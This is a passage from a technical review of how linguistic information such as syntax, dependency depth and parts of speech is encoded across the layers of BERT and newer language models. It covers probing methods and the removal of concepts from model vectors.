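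At layer 16, the polar probe recovered 70.2% of links with the correct parent and type in the larger BERT, 62.9% in Llama 2 7B and 60.6% in Mistral 7B. BERT's lead is unsurprising because the two newer models process text only from left to right. The polar probe worked best with 128 dimensions, and it was no better than the distance probe at finding which words are linked.

### Errors on distant and deeply nested words

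Average scores can hide a probe's reliance on simple cues. Most dependency links join neighbouring words, so a probe can do fairly well by linking words that are close together. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested the distance and polar probes on ordinary web text and on 80,000 artificial sentences that vary one property at a time.

Adding adverbs between a subject and its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lengthens the gap without making the tree more complicated. A gap of three words lowered the probes' accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 0.4 on a 0-to-1 scale. Accuracy also fell with depth, and in web text the probes did no better than the untransformed vectors when the parent word was at depth 10. The predictability of the words made little difference.

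A single prepositional phrase can cause the probes to produce the wrong tree. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", for example, they tend to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". Such errors were more common when both nouns were singular or both plural, so that either could agree with the verb. The larger BERT made fewer of these errors than the left-to-right models.

The effects of word distance and depth compete in sentences such as "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves". The innermost subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are the deepest pair but are adjacent, while "mouse" and "moves" are nine words apart. The probes did better on the inner pairs, so word distance had the stronger effect.

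Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several possible causes: the training data consists mainly of short links, the vectors may encode trees in a way that a linear transformation distorts, or the models may not represent these sentences correctly. The probes still did far better overall than a baseline that used only word distance. The tests scored links, not predicted depths, but the results give reason to doubt that a high average depth correlation extends to the deepest words, which are rare in ordinary text.

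### Building the tree across layers

Links near the root may form at different layers from links inside phrases. *Derivational Probing* (2025) tests this by applying distance probes to 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia. It separates the links between the root verb (depth 0) and its direct dependents (depth 1) from the links inside the subject, the object and other phrases.

The study summarises each group of links by its *expected layer*,

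$$E = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell \,\big(S(\ell) - S(\ell-1)\big)}{\sum_{\ell} \big(S(\ell) - S(\ell-1)\big)}$$

where $S(\ell)$ is the share of links that the probe finds when it can use a weighted average of all layers up to $\ell$. If the score rises by 20 points at layer 2 and by 10 at layer 5, for instance, the expected layer is 3.

In both sizes of BERT, links inside phrases had lower expected layers than links to the root verb, for all four sentence patterns tested. The study describes this as bottom-up construction, in which BERT first assembles phrases such as "a major stir" and then connects them to the verb. In GPT-2, the two kinds of link had similar expected layers. Word distance could explain some of the pattern in BERT, because links inside a phrase are often shorter than links to the verb and probes find short links more easily.

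*Derivational Probing* also relates this timing to grammatical errors. BERT had to prefer "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" to the same sentence with "avoids". For sentences the model got wrong, the links to the root verb tended to form earlier in the smaller BERT and later in the larger one. The paper infers that there is an optimal time to connect the phrases. But the evidence for this is thin, because the two models failed on only 16 and 17 of 1,000 sentences and the effects went in opposite directions.

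### Depth in trees that are not grammatical

In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied trees unrelated to grammar. They gave language models a small binary tree with numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path between two or three nodes. They then tried to predict each node's depth and the distances between nodes from the vectors in the model's answer.

Their depth probe is a regression, as Mamou and colleagues had proposed for dependency depth. After reducing the vectors to their 10 main directions, they looked for a single direction along which depth increases. The best correlations were between 0.37 and 0.42 for three reasoning models based on Alibaba's Qwen, and between 0.21 and 0.34 for three Qwen chat models. These figures are not comparable with BERT's 0.87, because the trees had at most three levels and the vectors only 10 dimensions.

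The researchers also applied the probes to trees one or two levels deeper than any in the training data. The distance probe still worked well, but the correlation for depth was only about 0.2 to 0.3. Dawes and colleagues suggest that a model can represent distance by the relative positions of nodes, but needs a stable reference to the root to represent depth.

To test whether the models use this information, the researchers removed the depth and distance directions from the vectors while the models generated their answers. Accuracy on the tree task fell about as much as when they removed the same number of main directions of variation. The test doesn't isolate depth, because five of the six removed directions came from the distance probe.

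They did remove depth alone in a test on maths word problems, where depth describes how the steps of a solution build on each other. Another language model judged which steps depended on which. On the problems the chat model had originally solved, removing the depth direction lowered accuracy by 18.4 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for random directions. For the reasoning model, the drops were 3.0 and 2.7 points, a difference of one problem out of 364.

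## What the labels say about lower and higher layers

Before neural networks became standard, many natural language processing (NLP) programs worked as a pipeline. One component tagged parts of speech, the next used the tags to parse the sentence, and later ones found names and worked out who did what to whom. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) argues that BERT's layers carry out these steps in roughly the same order. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) reached a similar view, placing surface information at the bottom of BERT, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top.

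Word identity fits this order because information about a visible word decreases with depth in BERT. The order of the other four labels is much less certain.

### Two ways to assign a layer to a task

Tenney and colleagues trained probes to predict a label from the vectors for one or two stretches of text. For parts of speech, the stretch is a single word. For entities, it is a whole name, so the probe doesn't have to find where the name begins and ends. For dependencies, the probe receives two linked words and predicts the type of link, such as subject or object, rather than depth.

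The input to each probe is a mixture of layers. For word $i$ in a model with $L$ layers, it is

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)}\, h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad s = \text{softmax}(a)$$

where $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the word's vector at layer $\ell$. The softmax makes the *scalar mixing weights* $s^{(\ell)}$ positive and makes them add up to 1. Training adjusts $a$ and $\gamma$ together with the rest of the probe, so a layer that helps with the task should receive a large weight. The *centre of gravity* is the average layer number under these weights:

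$$E_s = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, s^{(\ell)}$$

The second measure, *cumulative scoring*, uses a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. The *expected layer* is the average layer number, weighted by the gain from each added layer. Only gains from layer 1 upwards count, so the expected layer ignores what a probe can already predict from layer 0. For parts of speech, a probe on layer 0 gets about 90% right, so the expected layer reflects only where the last few points of accuracy come from. *Derivational Probing* later used the same formula to calculate an expected layer for the links in a dependency tree.

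The main figure of Tenney and colleagues gives these values for the larger BERT, which has 24 layers:

| Task | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3.39 | 11.68 |
| Type of phrase | 3.79 | 13.06 |
| Entity type | 4.64 | 13.16 |
| Type of dependency link | 5.69 | 13.75 |
| Semantic role (who did what to whom) | 6.54 | 13.63 |
| Coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing) | 9.47 | 15.80 |

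Both measures put parts of speech first, entity types second and dependency links third, so a label most people would call semantic comes before a plainly syntactic one. The abstract of *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* lists parsing before entities, which is true of phrases but not of dependencies.

The centres of gravity are weak evidence of where each kind of information is located. A probe that gave all 25 layers the same weight would have a centre of gravity of 12, and the values for parts of speech, entities and dependencies are all within 1.75 of that. The expected layers for the three labels are further apart, but they span only 2.3 layers out of 24. An average can also fall near a layer that contributes nothing. If a task's only gains were 8 points at layer 1 and 1 point at layer 20, its expected layer would be 3.1.

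### Sentences that BERT resolves out of order

The order in the table is an average over many sentences, and individual sentences can depart from it. Tenney and colleagues followed the probes' predictions from layer to layer in the smaller BERT. One example begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", where "smoked" means "beat easily" and "toronto" is a team. The predicted semantic role of "toronto", the thing smoked, was stable by layer 2 or 3. The predicted entity type changed from geo-political entity to organisation only between layers 3 and 7. In a classical pipeline the entity type would come first. Here the role may have helped to determine the type, since what is beaten in the playoffs is a team rather than a city, but the probes can't confirm that.

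The other example begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where "China Today" is the name of an organisation. In the lower layers, "today" is labelled as an ordinary noun and a date. Its part of speech changes to proper noun in layers 3 to 5 and its entity type to organisation in layers 4 and 5, so the two changes overlap. From layer 6 onwards, "China Today" emerges as the one doing the blacking out. A strict pipeline would have labelled "today" an ordinary noun at the first step and passed the error on to later steps.

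The abstract says that BERT "often" adjusts the order in this way. Two chosen sentences don't show how often.

### Flat curves

The expected layer can also differ greatly from the layer where a probe scores highest. In the larger BERT, the linear probes of Liu, Gardner and colleagues were most accurate on parts of speech at layers 13 and 14, while the expected layer is 3.39. Both can be true because most of the gain comes in the early layers and the last fraction of a point comes much later. So one could defend saying that BERT handles parts of speech at layer 3 or at layer 13, though the layer 3 description sounds much more like a pipeline.

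For the smaller BERT, the best single layer is 6 for parts of speech and 9 for entities. Part-of-speech scores vary by only 0.41 points from layer 4 to layer 10, and entity scores by only 0.29 points from layer 8 to layer 11. Both are therefore very close to their best from layer 8 to layer 10, so the different peaks alone don't establish an order between the two labels.

The entity scores level off later than the part-of-speech scores, but the range used to define their plateau is stricter. It is 0.29 points, only 1% of what context adds for entities, while the part-of-speech range is 0.41 points, or 6% of what context adds for parts of speech. With the same relative tolerance, the entity plateau might well start earlier.

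### The effect of context length

Tasks also differ in how far apart the relevant words are, and this could produce an order that has nothing to do with syntax or meaning. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, 2021) tested this with the smaller BERT and seven of the same tasks, leaving out parts of speech. The paper defines *context length* as the distance between the first and last tokens that the probe has to label. This is the length of the name for an entity, and roughly the length of the link for a dependency.

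For dependencies, semantic roles, coreference and relations between entities, the expected layer rose as examples with longer contexts were included. When examples were grouped by similar length, dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities in every group. The order reversed when dependencies of length 9 or more were compared with entities of length 3 to 5. A dataset with many long dependencies and short entities can therefore give dependencies a higher expected layer overall, even if their expected layer is lower at every length.

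This may be why dependencies come after entities in the table for the larger BERT, since names are usually short and dependency links can be long. Slobodkin and colleagues didn't test that model, so the explanation is only plausible.

Varying the mixture of lengths for each task can produce 196 of the 5,040 possible rankings of the seven tasks. The order is therefore not arbitrary, and some pairs of tasks stay in the same order whatever the mixture. Giving two tasks the same distribution of lengths increased the difference between their expected layers more than fiftyfold for one pair and reduced it by 86% for another.

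Context length does not fully measure how much context a label needs, especially for entities. In "Hershey raised its prices", the name is one word long, but the evidence that Hershey is a company is in the words around it. Comparing entities and dependencies at "equal" lengths may therefore still favour dependencies.

### Statistical tests of the order

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested the published results statistically. They numbered eight tasks in pipeline order and correlated the numbers with the tasks' expected layers (0.93) and centres of gravity (0.32). With only eight tasks, a correlation of 0.32 is indistinguishable from zero.

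They question the strong correlation because an expected layer treats layer numbers as quantities, as if layer 20 were ten times layer 2, while they consider the numbers to be only an order. Instead, they rank the layers by how much each one adds to a task and compare that ranking with the order of the layers. A coefficient of 1 would mean that every layer adds less than the one below it, so tasks that depend on deep layers should score low.

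| Task | Expected layer | Niu and colleagues' coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3.39 | 0.659 |
| Type of dependency link | 5.69 | 0.493 |
| Coreference | 9.47 | 0.428 |
| Type of phrase | 3.79 | 0.413 |
| Entity type | 4.64 | 0.377 |

Parts of speech are still the shallowest, but entities are now deeper than dependencies, and coreference is shallower than phrases. The coefficients are approximate because Niu and colleagues had to read the rankings off unlabelled bar charts. The largest gain for every task comes in the first four layers, and for six of the eight tasks it comes in the first layer. The tasks that seem "higher" mostly have gains spread more evenly over the network. Niu and colleagues conclude that the results fit a pipeline no better than a model in which surface, syntactic and semantic information run in parallel through all the layers.

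The results of Jawahar and colleagues look weaker still. They used ten tasks about whole sentences: two on surface features such as sentence length, three on syntax and five on meaning. The surface tasks peak at layers 3 and 4 of the smaller BERT, while all three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic ones peak between layers 6 and 9. The ten tasks score 0.60 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the expected order, but the score falls to 0.27 without the surface tasks. Some of the labels are also disputable, because the "semantic" tasks include recognising tense and whether the subject is singular, which many linguists would call grammar.

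To test whether the old probes were the problem, Niu and colleagues built a new one, *GridLoc*, which learns separate weights for each layer and word position and can vary them from sentence to sentence. They trained it with 20 random seeds. The match with the expected order was again moderate across all ten tasks (0.50) and weak without the surface tasks (0.13). The preferred layer also varied. For tense, its standard deviation across sentences was 2.4 layers in a 12-layer network. For detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the standard deviation was 2.2 layers with one seed and 0.8 with another.

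These tests are consistent with the lowest step of the pipeline, which places surface information and word forms near the bottom. They show that the evidence for an order between syntax and meaning is weak, but not that the two peak at the same layer.

### Different layers for different parts of speech

A single layer number for "part of speech" also hides differences within the label. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) repeated the analysis on Dutch text with a Dutch BERT and the multilingual BERT, which are the same size. Both models roughly followed the pipeline order. The mixing weights peaked at layers 5 to 9, and always earlier in the multilingual model. The position of a label therefore depends on what a model has learned as well as on the label.

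They looked at parts of speech more closely by training a separate probe on each of the 13 layers of both models, 26 in all. On 85% of the test words, every probe was right. They set these aside and examined the remaining 1,720 words, which at least one probe had mislabelled:

- Scores for closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, rose for about six layers and then stayed level.
- Nouns and proper nouns improved quickly, while verbs kept improving for more layers.
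- Adjectives and adverbs got worse in the upper layers, where probes found them harder to tell apart from other classes.

Probes also more often mistook proper nouns for pronouns or auxiliary verbs in the lower half of the network, and more often confused nouns with adjectives in the upper half. The overall score can therefore barely change from one layer to the next even when many words become easier to label and many others become harder.

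The closed classes stayed steady here, which is surprising because they lost the most separation with depth in the manifold capacity results. The choice of words may explain the difference. A determiner that some probe gets wrong is probably ambiguous, and BERT's point clouds for ambiguous words also became easier to separate with context.

de Vries and colleagues also found cases in which adding a layer to the mixture improved the score, although a probe on that layer alone did worse than a probe on the layer below. The new layer must have supplied something useful while losing something else. They recommend combining layers instead of looking for the best one.

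GridLoc gave a similar result when Niu and colleagues trained it to predict the depth of a sentence's whole tree. It relied on prepositions at around layer 3, verbs at around layer 5 and nouns at around layer 7, and the researchers don't know why. Here, though, the layers correspond to different word classes rather than different levels of language.

### Newer models

Most of this evidence comes from BERT, and so does most of the wider literature. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in language models, published up to July 2025. BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results, and only 13% of the studies compare models that read in both directions with models that read from left to right. The number of probing studies on bidirectional models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after an influential critique of the method.

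Graichen and colleagues report that earlier reviews place much of a model's syntactic information in the middle layers. Structural probes also do best on BERT's middle layers. Both results differ from the "syntax first" claim, which would put syntax in the lower layers and meaning in the middle ones.

#### Meaning in the early layers of Llama

In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) tested only meaning, at three levels of complexity. The smaller of his two models, Llama 3.2 3B, has 28 layers. He gave it short texts such as "An apple" and trained linear classifiers to predict, for example, whether the object is edible.

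| What the classifier predicts | Example | Layers with the best scores |
|---|---|---|
| A property of one object | Is an apple edible? | 2–7 |
| A relation between two objects | Are a church and an organ related? | 8–12 |
| An analogy between four objects | Is a seed to a tree as an egg is to a chicken? | 10–15 |

The meaning of a single word is thus available in the first quarter of the network. That is hard to reconcile with a strict order in which syntax comes first, though Bogdan didn't test syntax in the same model. The number of words that the model has to combine does increase with depth.

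He then added about 100 words of filler after each text and read the vector of the last filler word. The same properties now peaked in deeper layers. Whether an apple is edible is no more abstract a property when the word "apple" is further back in the text, so distance alone can make a label peak in a deeper layer. Slobodkin and colleagues had found much the same in BERT.

In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, relations and analogies peaked twice, at layers 12 to 16 and again at layers 25 to 33. Bogdan suggests that large models may contain more than one hierarchy. An average such as the expected layer could easily fall in the dip between the peaks.

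#### Boundaries that are hard to locate

Another way to test for stages is to look for boundaries between them. In *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Xu (2025) searched four Llama and four Qwen models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, for layers with sharp changes in the geometry of the vectors, the pattern of attention and the average score of seven probes. The probes include tests for part of speech, entity type and clause depth. The researchers found two boundaries in every model, which they interpret as dividing the network into local processing, then syntax and sentence meaning, then discourse.

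To see how stable the boundaries were, they repeated the detection on 1,000 resamples of the data. The intervals containing 95% of the results are very wide:

| Model | Layers | First boundary | 95% interval | Second boundary | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 10 | 2–24 | 23 | 8–30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 13 | 2–24 | 26 | 9–30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 28 | 3–62 | 55 | 16–76 |
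| Qwen1.5 14B | 40 | 2 | 2–2 | 9 | 6–8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 4 | 3–36 | 28 | 12–45 |

In six of the eight models, both intervals span 20 layers or more. Only Qwen1.5 14B has narrow intervals, and its second boundary falls outside the interval given for it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the width to gradual transitions rather than to a failure of the method. But if the transitions are that gradual, the evidence for separate stages is weak. The three signals also give different boundaries. In Llama 3 70B, they place the second boundary at layers 77, 55 and 28.

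The study can't show whether parts of speech come before entities in these models, because it averages the seven probe scores before looking for changes. It also averages the vectors of all the tokens in a text, so its results, unlike the BERT results, don't describe individual words.

#### Magnet tokens

Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) give the most direct recent support for the pipeline in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*. (Penn also co-wrote the 2022 critique.) Without using a probe, they measure how closely each token's vector matches the direction of every other token's vector in a text, and check whether this predicts the other vectors' lengths. They call the token a *repelling magnet* if vectors that point the same way tend to be short, and an *attracting magnet* if they tend to be long.

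In tests of BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 3B, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B on 100 paragraphs, function words such as "the" and "was" tended to be repelling magnets in the early layers. The correlation between a token's magnetism and whether it was a function word or a content word reached 0.8 in these layers and declined in deeper ones.

This shows that early layers treat function words differently, but not necessarily that they process syntax. Whether a word is a function word is nearly always clear from the word itself, so the result is equally consistent with early layers encoding word form first.

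To test what the magnets do, the researchers fine-tuned one BERT model on part-of-speech tagging and another on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They replaced the vectors of strong repelling magnets in layers 1 to 3 and strong attracting magnets in layers 10 to 12 with zeros. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of random tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

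| Layer | Tagging, random tokens removed | Tagging, magnets removed | Sentiment, random tokens removed | Sentiment, magnets removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0 | 6.8 | 77.9 | 61.1 |
| 2 | 78.5 | 11.3 | 83.8 | 80.8 |
| 3 | 85.8 | 42.7 | 89.6 | 81.8 |
| 10 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 91.7 | 85.1 |
| 11 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 91.0 | 76.3 |
| 12 | 92.9 | 90.2 | 90.4 | 69.6 |

Liu, Srinivasan and Penn conclude that early magnets matter for syntax and late ones for meaning. The contrast at layer 1 is smaller than it looks, because the sentiment accuracy of 61.1% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Layer 2 is better evidence, since tagging accuracy collapses there while sentiment accuracy barely drops. Even so, tagging requires a correct answer for every word, including those whose vectors are now zero, while sentiment requires only one answer per text.

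The evidence for the late layers is less convincing. At layers 10 and 11, tagging accuracy is 94.9% whichever tokens are removed. The paper gives the accuracy with nothing removed as 91.5% for tagging and 94.9% for sentiment, but these two figures are probably swapped, since otherwise removing tokens would improve tagging. If so, the removals at these layers had no effect on tagging accuracy. The most likely reason is that the tagging model had few or no strong attracting magnets there to remove, in which case the test can't show whether late layers matter for tagging.

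### Three meanings of "higher-level"

Much of the disagreement comes from using "higher-level" in three senses. A label can be higher-level because it needs more context, because it stands out at a later layer, or because linguistic theory treats it as more abstract. These three properties often don't coincide for the five labels, although the pipeline claim assumes they do.

| Label | Context needed | Best layer in the smaller BERT | Place in linguistic theory |
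|---|---|---|---|
| Word | None if the word is visible | 0 | Word form |
| Part of speech | Little: the word alone predicts about 92% of tags | 6 | Word classes, basic syntax |
| Semantic tag | Some: the word alone predicts 77% to 85% of tags | 6 | Meaning of words, including logical ones |
| Named entity | Much: a list of known names reaches an F1 of about 60 | 9 | What names refer to |
| Dependency depth | Most: one word can occur at many depths | 7 | Sentence structure |

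The layers come from different probes (linear probes for parts of speech, semantic tags and entities, lexeme probes for words, and the structural probe for depth), so differences of a layer or two mean little. The context column is also approximate, because its figures come from different tests.

Dependency depth changes position the most across the three orders. It depends on context more than any other label, but linguistic theory places it in syntax, below meaning, and its best layer is in the middle of BERT. Semantic tags have the opposite mismatch. They describe meaning, but many can be determined from the word itself, and they peak together with parts of speech.

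How much context a label needs explains more of the evidence than whether it concerns syntax or meaning. In BERT, the expected layer for several tasks rises with the distance between the relevant words. Two kinds of syntactic link, or two aspects of meaning, can also appear at different layers. BERT forms links inside phrases in lower layers than links to the main verb, and in Llama a property of one object stands out in lower layers than a relation between two objects. Context doesn't explain everything, because semantic tags need more of it than parts of speech but don't peak in higher layers.

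It is therefore fairly safe to say that entity types are higher-level than parts of speech in BERT, because this is true in all three senses. The claim that semantic tags are higher-level than dependency depth is true only in the sense of linguistic theory.

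## What category labels cannot show

A high probe score means that a researcher can read a label from a model's vectors, but the model may never use that information. Manifold capacity has the same weakness, since it measures how well the vectors separate the categories and not what later layers do with the vectors.

### Readable information that the model may not use

To test for use, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a label from BERT's vectors and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. Their main experiments work on the top layer:

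1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the vectors.
2. Project the vectors so that this classifier can no longer tell the words apart. If $W$ holds its weights and $P$ is the projection, then $WPh = 0$ for every vector $h$.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, since other directions may also encode the label. Repeat until the newest classifier is at most one point better than always guessing the most common category.
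4. Feed the projected vectors to BERT's output layer and count how many words it still predicts correctly.

The first three steps are called *iterative nullspace projection*, or INLP. Any large change to the vectors could harm BERT's predictions, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives the percentage of words that BERT predicted correctly. When a word is visible, BERT only has to reproduce it.

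| Label removed | Categories | Visible words, before | After | Random removal | Hidden words, before | After | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, fine | 45 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 56.98 | 6.01 | 24.69 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 12 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 56.98 | 33.28 | 54.55 |
| Entity type | 19 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 57.71 | 48.39 | 56.88 |
| Start of a phrase | 2 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 57.71 | 56.89 | 57.46 |

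Removing coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy in predicting visible words by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 4. Removing entity types lowered it by 11 points, compared with 1 for random directions. Elazar and colleagues conclude that both properties matter for predicting words.

A probe identified phrase starts with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this information did not make BERT worse at predicting visible words. This is the clearest case of readable information going unused, although BERT may have used it in lower layers. For hidden words, removing the information from layer 5 or 7 lowered accuracy slightly.

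The researchers also tested phrase ends and types of dependency link. Across all six labels, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was only 0.09. Six labels are too few to rule out a connection, but a high probe score did not guarantee a large effect.

When the researchers removed coarse parts of speech from the vectors of hidden words, BERT's accuracy fell mainly on closed classes. It dropped from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT often replaced function words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final". One likely reason is that knowing a word is a determiner leaves few candidates, while knowing it is a noun leaves thousands.

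#### Damage to correlated properties

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue that using a probing classifier to remove a label's information from a representation also damages properties that correlate with the label. They prove that a classifier trained to maximize the margin between classes may rely on these properties even when it could predict every label correctly without them.

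In an invented example, each word's vector has two numbers. The first is positive for nouns and negative for verbs, but the model's prediction depends only on the sign of the second.

| Word | Original vector | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun A | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Noun B | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) |
| Verb A | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Verb B | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (0, 0) |

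The first number alone separates nouns from verbs with a margin of 1. Noun A and Verb A, the closest pair, also differ in the second number. Adding the two numbers therefore widens the margin to about 1.41, so the classifier uses both. Removing the classifier's direction erases the second number for Noun A and Verb A, and another round erases it for the remaining words. The model's predictions then collapse, and a researcher using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the model had been using part of speech.

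Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in practice. They trained classifiers that did not use a particular property, such as whether a sentence contains a negation, so removing that property with INLP should not have changed their accuracy. But when the property correlated with the task, accuracy fell to chance in a test on contradictions between sentences and below 60% in two tests on tweets. Removing random directions as a control doesn't guard against this error, because random directions seldom line up with the property the model uses. These were yes-or-no tasks about whole texts, so they don't show how much damage INLP does to word labels.

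Elazar and colleagues tried to check for such damage by giving the correct label back to BERT and retraining its output layer. With the coarse parts of speech restored, accuracy on hidden words rose to 66.5%, above the original 57.0%. This is weak evidence that the removal caused no such damage, because the correct tag adds information about the hidden word that the original model lacked.

#### Gentler ways to remove a label

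Two later methods don't depend on a trained classifier. *Mean projection* removes one direction per category, the difference between the category's average vector and the average of all the others. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a method of the same name, based on a proof that linear classifiers can learn nothing about a label exactly when every category has the same average vector:

$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid c] = \mathbb{E}[h] \quad \text{for every category } c$$

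Of all the linear adjustments that achieve this, LEACE moves the vectors least. In the invented example, the average noun is (2, 0) and the average verb is (−2, 0). Both methods would therefore change only the first number, and the model's predictions would stay the same.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the part-of-speech experiments with all three methods. The table gives their results for visible words. BERT predicted these words with 94.12% accuracy before any removal.

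| Method | Fine tags removed | Random removal | Coarse tags removed | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 14.60 | 4.86 | 72.95 | 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 65.39 | 93.85 | 86.87 | 94.05 |
| LEACE | 70.96 | 94.01 | 90.18 | 93.95 |

The original INLP result for fine tags did not replicate, because random removal did more harm than targeted removal. But the comparison was unfair, because INLP needed 765 directions to remove the fine tags, and removing 765 random directions leaves almost nothing of a 768-dimensional space. Directions from successive INLP classifiers overlap much more, so they remove fewer dimensions. For hidden words, INLP used 900 directions but removed only about 440 dimensions. The failed replication is therefore better evidence about INLP than about whether BERT uses part of speech.

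Mean projection and LEACE show more clearly that removing part of speech lowers accuracy, though by much less than INLP suggested. Removing random directions barely changes accuracy. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues couldn't retest entity types because the data was unavailable, so the evidence that BERT uses them still depends on INLP.

Neither method can separate part of speech from the properties that accompany it. The tag TO covers only the word "to", so removing the tag also removes much of what identifies the word. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) offers some reassurance for content words. Removing syntactic features from a translation network with LEACE only slightly reduced its accuracy at translating single content words from English into Japanese. But part of speech is harder to separate from word identity in function words, which are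 also affected most when part of speech is removed.

#### Where the effect appears

Removing a label can do the most harm at a different layer from the one where the label is easiest to read. *LEACE* reports an experiment that removed coarse part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time, with no words masked. Removal had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. Linear probes for parts of speech do best at earlier layers, according to the paper.

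Removing part-of-speech information from an early layer of BERT may look harmless because later layers can reconstruct it, so a small effect there doesn't necessarily mean that BERT starts using part of speech late. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse tags from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers could still recover most of them, scoring 6 to 13 points below normal. After removal from a higher layer, the shortfall was 17 to 46 points. The result also depends on whether the researcher takes vectors for hidden or visible words. With hidden words, removal had the largest effect around layer 3 and at layer 12.

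To prevent such recovery, *LEACE* also removes part of speech from every layer of left-to-right models in turn. The table gives the prediction error in bits per byte of text.

| Model | Nothing removed | Random removal | Part of speech removed | Guessing from token frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| Llama 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

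The paper takes this as strong evidence that the models rely on part of speech. That seems reasonable for Llama, but Pythia did worse than a predictor that ignores context. Losing part-of-speech information can't explain this by itself, so removing it probably also left later layers with vectors they could not process properly.

#### Removing only a few directions

In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) looked for the fewest dimensions in which a probe with a hidden layer could come within five points of its best accuracy. To predict the 45 parts of speech from BERT's representations, the probe needed only 4 to 10 dimensions, depending on the layer, compared with 26 to 256 for random tags.

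They then found a three-dimensional subspace that distinguishes verb forms and a four-dimensional one that distinguishes noun forms. They removed each subspace from BERT's top-layer vector for a hidden word in sentences such as "The author that the senators hurt is okay". BERT was correct if it scored "author" above "authors" when the noun was hidden, and "is" above "are" when the verb was hidden.

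Removing the noun subspace weakened BERT's preference for the correct noun but not for the correct verb. Removing the verb subspace had the opposite effect. BERT could still predict which kind of word was needed. Without the noun subspace, the total probability it gave to nouns in the subject position fell only from 0.85 to 0.82.

General damage can't easily explain effects this specific, so the experiment is a good but narrow reply to Kumar and colleagues. The test used three sets of 13 sentences, each in four versions, and changed only the last vector before the output. It shows that BERT's output layer uses the difference between singular and plural forms, which is a small part of what the tags cover.

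### Labels that stand in for one another

A probe trained on one label can succeed by using information about another, because the five labels overlap heavily. Most words have one usual part of speech, names are nearly always proper nouns, and hand-written rules assigned many of the semantic tags based on part of speech and entity type. So even if a model uses the information that a probe finds, that information may be about a label other than the one the probe was trained on.

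Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, deal with this by reversing the direction of the test. Their *encoding probe* is a linear regression that predicts a model's vectors from a set of known features. Its score is the share of the variation in the vectors that the features leave unexplained:

$$U = \frac{\text{squared prediction error}}{\text{total squared variation}} = 1 - R^2$$

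The researchers measure what a group of features contributes by leaving it out, refitting the regression and seeing how much $U$ rises. If another group supplies the same information, the rise is zero.

Suppose all the features together leave 50% unexplained, and this rises to 53% without syntax, 62% without words and 75% without both. Of the 25 points lost by removing both, only syntax accounts for 3 and only words account for 12. The other 10 could come from either group, and regression cannot show which.

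Shen and colleagues applied the method to about 180,000 tokens from audiobook transcripts. Leaving out either the syntactic or the word features made BERT's vectors harder to predict, and leaving out the word features made the larger difference. RoBERTa and ModernBERT gave similar results. The researchers conclude that syntax contributes something that word identity can't account for.

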